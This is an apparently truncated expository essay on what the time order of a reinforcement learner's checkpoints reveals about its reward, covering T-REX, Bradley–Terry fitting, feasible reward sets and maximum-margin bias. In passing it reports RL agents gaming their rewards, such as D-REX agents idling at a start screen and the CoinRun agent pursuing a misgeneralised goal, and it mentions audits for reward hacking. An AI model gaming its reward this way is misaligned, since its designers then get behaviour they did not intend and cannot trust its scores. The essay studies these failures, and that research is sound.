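# What the time order of a learner's trajectories can and cannot reveal about its reward

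## What does it mean to learn a reward from the order of training?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. A reward function scores each step the agent takes, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function that would account for an agent's recorded behaviour. Most IRL methods assume that the agent is already good at its task, but since about 2019 some researchers have tried to infer the reward of an agent that is still learning. The simplest method needs little more than the date of each recording. The observer assumes that later behaviour is better than earlier behaviour, and fits a reward function that scores later behaviour higher.

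Suppose engineers are training a simulated two-legged robot to walk. Its state is the position and speed of its body and joints, and its action is a set of torques for its motors. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. If the engineers run the robot for 1,000 time steps and record every state and action, the record is a trajectory. The robot gets a reward of one point for each metre it moves forward. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, which here equals the distance covered (many definitions shrink later rewards by a discount factor). From time to time the engineers save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint. The robot falls over after half a metre when run from the first checkpoint, crawls two metres from the second, and staggers six metres from the third. The robot is the learner. The observer has the recordings of these three runs but has never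 seen the engineers' code, and wants to find out what the robot was rewarded for. The reward function in that code is the true reward.

### Why watch a learner?

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) introduced the setting with the example of a board game. Alice's grandfather teaches her a traditional Japanese game while Bob, who speaks only French, watches. Alice practises until she can beat her grandfather, who is not an expert. Bob could copy her final play and become about as good as she is, but if he can work out what counts as winning, he can keep improving and beat them both.

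In slides on the same work, Jacq and colleagues mention two practical cases: an agent whose reward the observer cannot see, and a person in training whose environment the observer can barely access. The observer also cannot always wait for the learner to finish. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, point to settings with several agents, where each must guess the others' goals before any of them is an expert. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of a film recommender whose user is still finding out which films they like.

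Auditing is a newer motive. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats the outputs of a language model tuned on human feedback as an expert's demonstrations and tries to recover the hidden reward behind the tuning. *IR³* (2026) similarly uses IRL to reconstruct the objective that a model picked up in training and search it for signs of reward hacking, which is scoring well in ways the designers did not intend.

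A learner can give more evidence about its reward than an expert. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any expert's behavior perfectly, but it cannot explain why a learner improves. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* that a single pair of trajectories with different ranks is enough to rule it out. Learners also reach situations that experts avoid. Ramponi and colleagues give the example of a driver on an unfamiliar circuit, who gets into many different situations, some of them dangerous, while an expert's laps cover only a narrow range of them. The learner's mistakes and corrections show what to avoid.

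But the evidence helps only an observer who has some idea of how behaviour depends on reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call such an idea a behavioural model. In the usual models of experts, the agent is optimal, or optimal with some randomness. An observer of a learner could try to model the learning algorithm itself, as Jacq's and Ramponi's groups do. Ordering trajectories by time requires much weaker assumptions, and the method for using that order comes from work on rankings.

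### From a ranking to a reward

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, turns scores into probabilities of winning. If two items have scores $x$ and $y$, the probability that the first beats the second is

$$P(x \text{ beats } y) = \frac{e^{x}}{e^{x}+e^{y}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-y)}}.$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference. Equal scores give one half, and a lead of 1.5 gives about 0.82.

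Brown and colleagues built their method, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), on this formula. The items are trajectories, and the score of a trajectory is its return under a reward function that the method has yet to find. A neural network with adjustable weights $\theta$ takes in a state $s$ and puts out a predicted reward $\hat r_\theta(s)$. Write $\hat J_\theta(\tau)$ for the sum of these predictions over a trajectory $\tau$, and $\tau_i \prec \tau_j$ when trajectory $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, takes the Bradley–Terry probability of each observed ranking and adds up the negative logarithms:

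$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \log\left(1 + e^{-(\hat J_\theta(\tau_j) - \hat J_\theta(\tau_i))}\right).$$

Each term in the loss is small when the network gives the higher-ranked trajectory the larger total reward. If the predicted rewards sum to 2.0 for the better trajectory and 0.5 for the worse, that pair adds about 0.2 to the loss. If the totals are swapped, it adds 1.7. This is ordinary classification of which trajectory in a pair is better. The network needs no access to the environment and takes only states as input, not actions.

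For the simulated running tasks, Brown and colleagues trained an agent on the true reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 500 training steps and saved a checkpoint every five steps. They recorded one trajectory of 1,000 time steps from each checkpoint, sorted the trajectories by true return, and kept only a low-scoring stretch of the list. In the hardest version of HalfCheetah, a task in which a two-legged body has to run, they kept the nine worst.

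Nine trajectories make only 36 pairs, too few to train a network on, so T-REX compares shorter stretches of them. It picks two trajectories at random, takes a stretch of 50 time steps from each, and adds up the predicted rewards over each stretch. It then trains the network so that these sums predict which stretch came from the higher-ranked trajectory. Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 such pairs. They acknowledge that the labels can be wrong, because each stretch is ranked by its whole trajectory, and a good stretch of a poor run is therefore labelled worse than a bad stretch of a better run.

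For Atari games, they added a rule that the stretch from the better trajectory must not start earlier in the game than the stretch from the worse one. They found that this worked better, and suggest that it favours rewards that grow as the player makes progress. The rule also adds a second time order to the data, the order within each game, so it somewhat favours anything that simply builds up as a game goes on.

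Finally, T-REX trains a new agent from scratch on the fitted reward. In the running tasks, the new agent's reward was the average output of five separately trained networks, together with a standard penalty for large joint torques. The penalty alone did not produce forward motion, so that motion came from the fitted reward. Brown and colleagues then scored the new agent on the true reward. Ordinary imitation aims to match the demonstrator, but an agent that optimises a fitted reward can in principle outperform the demonstrator, and the new agent did so in many of their tests.

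### Replacing the judge with the clock

Up to this point, the ranking of trajectories has come from their true return or, in other experiments, from people comparing videos. Near the end of the paper, Brown and colleagues instead order the trajectories from the running tasks by when PPO produced them, earliest to latest. The network and the loss stay the same, but $\prec$ now comes from this time order, with no judgment of quality. The fitted rewards still gave useful policies in most of these tests.

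A time label marks one trajectory as better than another because it comes from a later checkpoint. The true return no longer determined the order of the trajectories, but it was still used to select which ones went into each test, since the sets were the worst nine, the worst twelve and so on.

When someone compares two videos of the robot, their answer reflects some of their view about walking. A time label such as "checkpoint 60 beats checkpoint 20" is fixed before the robot takes its first step, and it would be the same if the engineers had rewarded backflips. The labels alone therefore hold no information about the reward, and the network can learn about it only from how late trajectories differ from early ones. Many of those differences may have nothing to do with what the engineers rewarded.

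The label can also be wrong. For "later" to mean "better", the learner's expected return must have risen between the two checkpoints, and the two recordings must be fair samples of what each checkpoint usually does. If the trajectories are cut up, the two short stretches must be fair samples too. Ramponi and colleagues object to the first condition because many reinforcement learning algorithms do not improve at every step, and people who are learning have setbacks. These errors are noise, and more data can average some of it out. A steady difference between early and late behaviour is a harder problem because it recurs in each additional pair and does not average out.

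In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) make much the same assumption to audit language models, using two checkpoints instead of dozens. They trained a copy of a language model to write less toxic text, then gave the original and the copy the same prompts. In each pair of answers, they treated the trained copy's answer as the later one and labelled it as preferred, then fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to the pairs. Their method returns a probability distribution over rewards rather than a single best guess, because they assume that several rewards will fit.

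### What the data can settle

In IRL, the feasible set contains every reward function that agrees with the observed data. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines it for an optimal expert as every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal, and for a suboptimal expert as every reward under which the policy falls short of optimal by an amount within a known range. For time labels, the natural counterpart is every reward whose returns rank the trajectories in the order of their checkpoints.

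A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, up to differences stated in advance. Some differences are harmless. Measuring the robot's progress in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every reward by 100 but doesn't change how it should walk. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) removes this freedom to rescale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one. Potential shaping, which adds to each step's reward the discounted potential of the next state minus that of the current one, also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Rewarding the robot for each second it stays upright is not harmless, because it could then do very well by standing still.

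Skalse and Abate formalize this idea. Let $f$ be the function that maps a reward to the data an observer would see, and let $R^*$ be the true reward. Even with unlimited data, the observer cannot distinguish $R^*$ from any other reward $R$ with $f(R) = f(R^*)$. This ambiguity is harmless for a given task if all of these rewards lead to the same answer, such as the same optimal policy.

One of Skalse and Abate's examples is the comparison of trajectories, where $f(R)$ is the ordering of all possible trajectories by their return under $R$. Time labels resemble this ordering, and T-REX treats them as equivalent to it, but they come from a different function $g$, which trains a learner on $R^*$, saves checkpoints, and orders the recordings by date. An observer who fits $f$ to data from $g$ looks for a reward $R$ with $f(R) = g(R^*)$. Skalse and Abate call this mismatch misspecification, and in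 general the result is not guaranteed to be close to $R^*$. It may not even be possible to recover $R^*$. If the robot covered less ground at the third checkpoint than at the second, the true reward contradicts a time label and is excluded from the feasible set, while some irrelevant quantity that kept rising remains in it. Time labels also provide far less data than the example assumes, since they rank only the trajectories that one learner produced.

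### Three things called "the reward"

Papers on this subject often speak of an agent's reward, intent, objective and preferences interchangeably, but these words refer to at least three different things.

In the weakest sense, learning a reward from the order of training means finding a reward that predicts that order. Such a reward gives later trajectories higher totals, and an observer can test it on pairs of trajectories that weren't used to fit it. For the walking robot, distance covered would pass this test, and torso height or the number of steps before a fall might too.

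The true reward is a fact about the training run. Someone wrote it down, and anyone with the code can look it up.

A trained agent's goal, if it has one, can be quite different from the true reward, and is revealed by what the agent does when circumstances change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, and always put the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. An observer with time-ordered recordings from the training levels could fit their order with a reward for reaching the coin or a reward for going right, and perhaps with a reward for the number of obstacles cleared.

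*Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a reason to expect such gaps. On its account, a reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever inner routines led to the trash, such as recognising it and seeking it out, rather than giving the agent a goal. The agent's aims are whatever those routines amount to. This is an argument, but recent experiments fit it. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, then retrained most of them on a second object. Features of the first object still attracted the agents after the second stage, even when those features no longer earned any reward. Brown and Young measured this with the same logistic formula that T-REX uses, but their pairs recorded which of two objects an agent went to first. Scores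 fitted to such choices describe the agent, while scores fitted to time labels describe what changed during its training.

Methods that work from the order of training estimate the true reward at best, and often they only predict the order. They do not identify the trained agent's goal, because their data don't show what the agent does once the coin has moved. This doesn't matter for some purposes, such as Bob's aim of winning the board game, but it limits which faults an auditor can find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates goal misspecification, where developers train on a poor stand-in for what they want, from goal misgeneralisation, where the model learns the wrong goal from its training. An auditor who recovered the true reward exactly could detect a poor stand-in but would miss the CoinRun agent's fault, because its training reward was the coin all along. Bou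 and colleagues want to verify what language models "are truly trying to achieve", but they check their result against the toxicity classifier that supplied the training reward.

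## Which rewards fit one improving sequence equally well?

Many rewards can reproduce the order in which a learner's checkpoints appeared, because any quantity that rises steadily during training ranks them in that order. Some of these rewards are close to the true reward, some ignore the task, and some penalise it.

### Any steady rise is enough

An observer has trajectories from $K$ checkpoints, numbered in order of time. For any quantity $m$ that the observer can compute from a trajectory, $m_k$ is its average over the trajectories from checkpoint $k$. We call $m$ a monotone statistic if $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_K$. If the average falls at every checkpoint instead, changing the sign of $m$ makes it rise. For now, we assume that $m$ is the return under some reward function. For example, the number of upright steps is the return under a reward of one point per upright step.

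A reward fits the order if every checkpoint has a higher average return under it than the checkpoint before. The reward behind $m$ fits by definition, and so does any positive multiple of it. But $m$ can also carry other things along with it. Let $g$ be the return under any other reward, with averages $g_k$ that may rise, fall or jump about. Let $\delta$ be the smallest rise in $m$ from one checkpoint to the next, and let $D$ be the largest fall in $g$ (zero if it never falls). Then for any number $c > 0$,

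$$(c\,m_{k+1} + g_{k+1}) - (c\,m_k + g_k) \;\ge\; c\,\delta - D.$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever $c > D/\delta$, so $c\,m + g$ rises at every checkpoint and fits the whole order. An observer who knows only that $g$ stays between $-B$ and $B$ can use $c > 2B/\delta$, because $g$ cannot fall by more than $2B$.

Now let $g$ be the negative of the true return. If $c$ is large enough, the combined reward increases with $m$ and penalizes the agent for doing its task, yet it is consistent with every time label.

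This argument uses averages, so it compares policies rather than single trajectories. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats the two kinds of comparison separately, and T-REX compares single trajectories. The proof also works for single trajectories if every trajectory from a later checkpoint has a larger $m$ than every trajectory from an earlier one, with $\delta$ and $D$ measured between individual trajectories.

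The same point applies within a single run, with time steps in place of checkpoints. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes methods that use the time order within a successful demonstration to measure progress towards the goal.

### Four checkpoints

Suppose the engineers give the robot a new task in which it earns one point for reaching a mark on the floor and nothing else earns points. Each run lasts 50 time steps. At four checkpoints, the observer measures the share of runs that reach the mark and the average number of low-effort steps, in which the motors produce little torque. The number of low-effort steps increases because a practised gait wastes less energy, even though low effort is not part of the true reward.

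| Checkpoint | Success rate | Low-effort steps | Return under weights (−9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 14 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 17 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 23 | 15.8 |

Consider all rewards that pay $w_1$ for reaching the mark and $w_2$ for each low-effort step. The average return rises at every checkpoint if

$$0.2\,w_1 + 4\,w_2 > 0, \qquad 0.3\,w_1 + 3\,w_2 > 0, \qquad 0.2\,w_1 + 6\,w_2 > 0.$$

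Four checkpoints make six pairs, but the other three pairs are redundant because their inequalities are sums of these. The true reward, with weights (1, 0), satisfies all three inequalities. So does (0, 1), which gives no weight to success at the task. The weights (−9, 1) subtract nine points for each success, yet they also satisfy all three, with weighted sums of 2.2, 0.3 and 4.2.

If two pairs of weights satisfy the inequalities, so does their sum, and so does any positive multiple of either. The feasible set is therefore a convex cone, which in two dimensions is a wedge with its tip at the origin. This wedge runs from the direction (30, −1) through (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (−10, 1), excluding both edges. A reward that adds one point per low-effort step can therefore subtract any amount less than ten points for success and still fit the sequence. The general bound gives the same limit because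 success rises fastest, and the low-effort count rises most slowly, between the same two checkpoints, 2 and 3.

A robot trained on (−9, 1) would do best to lie still. It would collect 50 points from 50 low-effort steps, against 15.8 for the last checkpoint, and never reach the mark. A robot that always reaches the mark and takes 23 low-effort steps on the way would score $w_1 - 27w_2$ more than the still robot. This difference is 1 under the true reward and −36 under (−9, 1), so the four checkpoints do not determine which of the two robots is better.

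Lazzati and Metelli point out that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set, and reporting that loss. Here the worst-case loss would be large whichever robot the observer chose, but reporting it would at least give the observer a warning that an arbitrary choice from the cone would not.

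More comparisons can rule out more of the wrong rewards. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced D-REX, a variant of T-REX that adds random actions to a copied policy and ranks noisier runs as worse. They show that each ranked pair cuts the space of reward weights with a plane and rules out the weights on one side. If the cuts fell in random directions, each would remove about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so six would leave under 2%. However, they note that random cuts are not feasible in practice.

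Cuts from a single improving sequence are far from random, because its checkpoints all differ in much the same direction. One comparison leaves 50% of the weight pairs of length at most one, and the six comparisons in the example leave 49%. The second figure depends on units, and is 47% if success is a percentage. More checkpoints may not narrow the choice much. If ten features all rise at every checkpoint, every non-negative weighting of them except all zeros fits the order, and will still fit after a thousand more checkpoints that continue the trend.

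### When the wrong reward fits better

In the cases so far, the true reward has fit the sequence at least as well as the other candidates, but it can also fit worse. Suppose the success rates are 0.1, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.8, with the low-effort counts unchanged. The true reward ranks checkpoint 3 below checkpoint 2, so it orders five of the six pairs correctly, while the low-effort count still orders all six.

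The middle inequality becomes $-0.05\,w_1 + 3\,w_2 > 0$, and the cone now lies between the directions (−10.9, 1) and (60, 1). Every reward in the cone puts positive weight on low effort. Some, such as (50, 1), still put most of their weight on success, but the true reward is no longer feasible.

The Bradley–Terry loss leads to the same conclusion when the four averages are treated as the returns of four trajectories. A reward of zero everywhere has a loss of 4.16 over the six pairs. A reward for success alone has a minimum loss of 1.28, at a weight of about 13. Larger weights raise the loss because they also increase the error on the misordered pair. A reward of one point per low-effort step has a loss of 0.07, and larger weights bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Someone comparing the last two rewards by likelihood would choose the irrelevant one, low effort, with some confidence.

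The dip from 0.3 to 0.25 could be chance. With 100 runs from each checkpoint, the difference between two such success rates has a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than the dip. If the dip is chance, more runs would restore the order. If the learner really did get worse for a while, more runs would confirm that the true reward contradicts a time label. Chance dips are especially likely with sparse rewards, because each run gives a single yes or no, while an incidental count adds up over 50 steps and will often be smoother.

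### What the order leaves open

Even if only one statistic rose, its order would not determine the scale of the rewards, which seldom matters, or their offset. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that adding the same number to every score changes no Bradley–Terry probability. If all runs have the same length, the observer can therefore add a constant to the reward at every step without affecting any comparison. Requiring rewards to be non-negative does not solve the problem of rewards like (−9, 1), because adding nine points to every step makes that reward non-negative and leaves the ranking unchanged.

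Any increasing transformation of the trajectories' scores preserves their order, not just a change of scale or offset. Scores of 9.1, 11.3, 11.6 and 15.8 rank four checkpoints the same way as 1, 2, 3 and 1,000. But the gaps between scores matter when an agent faces risk. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example with a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Winning ranks above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so the ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether the agent should gamble.

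Human comparisons can reveal the gaps between returns, provided that people make the right kind of mistakes. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied an observer with unlimited comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour. If the judge never errs, the comparisons determine the reward up to a positive multiple at best, and less precisely in some environments. If the judge errs as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, mixing up pairs more often when their returns are close, the error rates show how far apart the returns are. With a known noise level, the comparisons then determine the exact reward of every possible step.

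Time labels lack the noise found in human preferences, because the later recording is always preferred, however much the robot improved. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) criticises ordinary human preference data because it usually contains one comparison per pair, which is too few to estimate how often one answer would be preferred. Repeating the comparison would not help with time labels, because the result never varies. Information about the size of an improvement can enter only indirectly, through how often similar behaviour appears at different checkpoints, and its effect on the fitted reward depends on the loss.

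Stronger guarantees need far more data than one learner supplies. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) consider a person who can compare any two partial trajectories of any length and who takes into account what is likely to happen next. They prove, under two axioms, that if a reward and a value function together account for all these preferences, then the reward also ranks every long-run prospect as the person would.

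### What the reward class rules out

Time labels are always consistent with one another, because ordering the recordings by date satisfies all of them. But the date is not a return, and a statistic can lead T-REX to the wrong reward only if some sum of per-step rewards can reproduce it, at least roughly.

Some statistics fail this test. Suppose the robot's route has two corners, and it can turn left or right at each. In early runs it goes left then right, or right then left, and in later runs it goes left both times or right both times. The number of matching turns has risen, but if the state at the second corner doesn't record the first turn, no per-step reward can rank both later runs above both earlier ones. The two later runs contain the same four turns as the two earlier runs, so their combined rewards must be equal. Recording the first turn in the state would remove the obstacle. The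 highest point reached in a run and the number of different rooms visited raise similar difficulties, because whether a step counts depends on what came before it.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove more generally, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, that no Markov reward can produce certain orderings of trajectories. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a Markov reward for a given ordering or shows that none exists. An observer could apply the idea to a time order. If no Markov reward fits, and the learner was trained on one, then the time order must rank some trajectories incorrectly by true return. If one does fit, the observer learns very little, because so many others would fit too.

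Limiting the network's inputs narrows the class further. For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues masked the on-screen score and number of lives so that the T-REX network could not simply read them. They also hid the oxygen meter and the count of rescued divers in Seaquest, and the car's race position in Enduro. This works for statistics that the observer has thought of, but the network can still infer others from the inputs that remain. For instance, T-REX does not receive the robot's torques, so it cannot count low-effort steps directly, but it does receive the joint speeds, which may be nearly as good.

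An unrestricted reward function can fit any order of recordings. A robot's joint angles are continuous, so each recording almost certainly contains an exact state that no other recording does. A reward function can assign each of these states its recording's rank and every other state zero, which reproduces the given order even if someone has shuffled the dates. Testing the reward on new recordings reveals this memorising. A reward based only on a statistic that rises steadily from one recording to the next would still pass the test, because the statistic keeps rising in the new recordings.

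Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that a fitted reward can do well on test comparisons even when robots trained on it do poorly at the task. They fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons in each of three simulated robot tasks. The labels came from the true return, so they had none of the faults of time labels. The table gives the share of unseen pairs that each fitted reward ordered correctly and how often robots trained on that reward succeeded at the task.

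| Task | Unseen pairs ordered correctly | Success when trained on the fitted reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In most recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a low signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of a low absolute distance. The two are equal until the spoon reaches the mouth, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the person's head. In all three tasks the fitted reward scored the bad policies above the good ones, so the fault lay in the reward, not in the training of the final agent. Tien and colleagues used recordings of an expert with varying amounts of added noise, not a learner's checkpoints, but a feature that tracks the true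 return across the recordings poses the same risk with either kind of data.

If the robot stays up longer at each checkpoint, a flat reward of one point per step perfectly fits the order of whole runs, regardless of what else the robot does. T-REX partly guards against this by comparing stretches of the runs. When both stretches last 50 steps, a flat reward adds the same amount to each side and cancels, so the comparisons give no reason to add a survival bonus.

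Comparisons between stretches of equal length give no reason to include or leave out a constant reward at every step, but the constant matters in tasks that can end early. Knox and colleagues describe a maze in which the agent loses one point per step until it reaches the goal. If it instead gains one point per step, every comparison between stretches of equal length stays the same, but the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

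The data do not determine the constant, so it depends on other parts of the method. On Atari games, both T-REX and D-REX pass the network's output through a logistic function before training the new agent, which makes every reward positive and so gives the agent a small reward for each extra step. The D-REX paper compares its agents with agents trained on a flat reward of one point per step, to test whether this bonus explains the method's success. The flat-reward agents scored 17,074 on Q\*bert against 22,544 for D-REX, and beat D-REX on Pong, but they scored 0 on Enduro and 1 on Seaquest, where a player can prolong the game by doing nothing. D-REX scored 248 and 801 on those two games, so it had learned more than survival. But some of its agents sat at the start screen collecting small rewards until the experimenters added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last.

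Stretches of equal length can also reveal how long a run lasted, because some states are reached only in long runs. A robot that falls after half a metre never gets ten metres from its start. A network that gives high rewards to positions ten metres out will therefore rank stretches from long runs above most others, even without a flat bonus. The T-REX results on Pong may include an example of this, although the rankings there came from true scores, not dates. Brown and colleagues report that the fitted reward overfitted to the poor recordings and favoured longer games with close scores.

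## Which of the tied rewards does Bradley–Terry fitting choose?

A fitting program returns only one reward, however many fit the order of the checkpoints. If the recordings are few enough to allow a perfect fit, the choice depends on the units of measurement and the training algorithm. With unlimited recordings from two checkpoints, the fitted reward approaches a measure of how much more probable each piece of behaviour became between them, which can be very different from the true reward.

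### Why a perfect fit never settles

If a reward ranks every pair of recordings correctly, doubling its weights doubles the gap in return within each pair. This moves the predicted probability of each observed label closer to one and lowers the Bradley–Terry loss. Each further doubling lowers the loss again. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no maximum-likelihood solution, meaning no finite set of weights makes the observed labels most probable.

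*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) gives the general condition for a finite solution when every item has its own free score. However one splits the items into two groups, each group must contain an item that has beaten an item in the other. Zermelo proved this condition in 1929 and Ford in 1957. Chess results tend to satisfy it because strong players sometimes lose to weaker ones. Checkpoints ranked by time never satisfy it because no earlier checkpoint beats the last one.

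The fitted weights therefore keep growing for as long as the program runs, but their direction settles down. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved this for linear models, which here means rewards that are weighted sums of features. Let $x_i$ be the later recording's feature totals minus the earlier recording's in pair $i$. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, tends towards the direction of

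$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every pair } i.$$

This is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that separates the two members of every pair by at least one point. Equivalently, among weight vectors of the same length, it makes the smallest gap as large as possible. The limit does not depend on the starting weights or, if it is small enough, the step size.

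The maximum margin appears because, under this loss, each pair pulls the weights towards $x_i$ with a strength of roughly $e^{-w \cdot x_i}$. A pair whose gap $w \cdot x_i$ is 20 points therefore pulls about 22,000 times less than one whose gap is 10. As the weights grow, nearly all the pull comes from the pairs with the narrowest gaps.

The direction converges slowly. After $t$ steps the loss has fallen to the order of $1/t$, but for almost all datasets the error in the direction is still of the order of $1/\log t$. The length of the weights grows like $\log t$, so the size of the fitted returns depends partly on how long the program ran. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore treats only the direction as meaningful. Brown and colleagues also discard the scale in T-REX, by dividing each network's output by its standard deviation before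 averaging the five networks.

The growing scale also distorts the loss on held-out data. In an image classifier that Soudry and colleagues trained, validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The classifier had become more confident in its remaining mistakes. An observer who chooses between two fitted rewards by their held-out loss may be comparing their scales more than their rankings, so the share of held-out pairs that each reward orders correctly is a safer measure.

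### Steps or hundreds of steps

In the four-checkpoint example, success rates and low-effort steps changed by (0.2, 4), (0.3, 3) and (0.2, 6) from one checkpoint to the next. The maximum-margin weights for these changes are about (0.033, 0.330). Only the comparison between checkpoints 2 and 3, the two that are hardest to tell apart, is tight. The weights therefore point in exactly the direction of the change between those two, and checkpoints 1 and 4 do not affect the limit.

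A robot that lies still takes 27 more low-effort steps than one that always reaches the mark, so walking earns more reward only if reaching the mark is worth more than 27 of those steps. Under these weights it is worth a tenth of one, so a robot trained on this reward would lie still.

Now suppose the observer counts low-effort steps in hundreds. The changes become (0.2, 0.04), (0.3, 0.03) and (0.2, 0.06), and the maximum-margin weights are about (4.8, 0.96). The second weight now applies to a hundred steps, so a success is worth 500 low-effort steps, and a robot trained on this reward would walk to the mark. The recordings and the feasible set are the same as before, but the maximum-margin rule picks a different reward from the set because changing the units changes which weights are shortest. The switch happens at batches of about 23 steps.

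Stopping the program early does not help. The first step from zero weights goes in the direction of the sum of all six pairwise differences, which is (2.4, 42) in the original units. After that step, a success is worth about 0.06 low-effort steps, even less than in the limit.

A common fix is to divide each feature by its standard deviation. Across these four checkpoints, that makes a success worth about 15.5 low-effort steps, and the robot still lies down. The scaling also makes this ratio depend on which checkpoints the observer saved, because a feature that varied more among them has a larger standard deviation and so gets a smaller weight per unit.

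### The choice of algorithm

The model can also be fitted with a penalty on large weights. Soudry and colleagues describe an earlier result by Rosset and colleagues that, as this penalty shrinks to zero, the fitted direction approaches a maximum-margin direction. The penalty determines how to measure the length of the weights. Penalizing the sum of squares gives the same direction as gradient descent. Penalizing the sum of absolute values tends to put all the weight on a few features.

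T-REX uses Adam, a popular training algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that for linear models Adam tends towards a different maximum margin, with the length of a weight vector measured by its largest entry. If every feature rises in every comparison, raising any weight up to the limit on length widens every reward gap, so all the features end up with equal weights. One unit of success is then worth the same as one unit of low effort, whatever units they are measured in.

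The table shows how many low-effort steps one success is worth under each method. The robot walks to the mark only if the number is above 27.

| Method | Steps counted singly | Steps counted in hundreds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.1 | 500 |
| Vanishing penalty on absolute values | 0 | Low effort has no value |
| Adam, using all pairs at each step | 1 | 100 |

Here the units affect which reward is chosen more than the algorithm does, but the algorithm could decide a closer case. Naming Adam doesn't fully specify the method, because the number of examples it processes at a time can also matter. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that when Adam processes one example at a time, it reaches the same answer as gradient descent on some datasets and different answers on others.

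All these theorems concern linear models. T-REX trains networks with three layers of 256 neurons for 10,000 steps, on batches of 64 pairs. Some of its labels for short stretches also contradict one another. Soudry and colleagues extend their result to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer. The robot's numbers therefore illustrate how a fit can depend on units and algorithms, but they do not predict what T-REX would return.

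The problem appears to extend beyond ties. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that training can favor a feature with large values even when that feature is sometimes wrong. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples, each labelled 1 or −1. One feature always equalled the label. A second feature, the shortcut, had the right sign in 90% of examples and was ten times as large. The other 298 features were noise. The model labelled every training example correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40% on test data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time.

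The model put a small weight on the large shortcut, which handled most of the examples, and used the noise features to fit the rest. This took a shorter weight vector than relying on the perfect feature. With time labels, the true return might similarly order every pair correctly and still get less weight than an irrelevant statistic that has larger values and misorders a tenth of the pairs.

Puli and colleagues propose loss functions that push every example towards the same margin. They prove that in a similar set-up, with more examples than features, a model with equal margins uses only the perfect feature. The idea doesn't carry over well to checkpoints, because the gap in return between checkpoints 1 and 3 is the sum of the gaps from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, so the three gaps cannot all be equal. Requiring equal gaps only between neighbouring checkpoints would favour a clock, since no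 statistic rises more evenly.

### When the total reward is fixed

Limiting the size of the rewards restores a finite solution but can also introduce errors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, which requires rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, contains a small counterexample to ranking methods such as T-REX.

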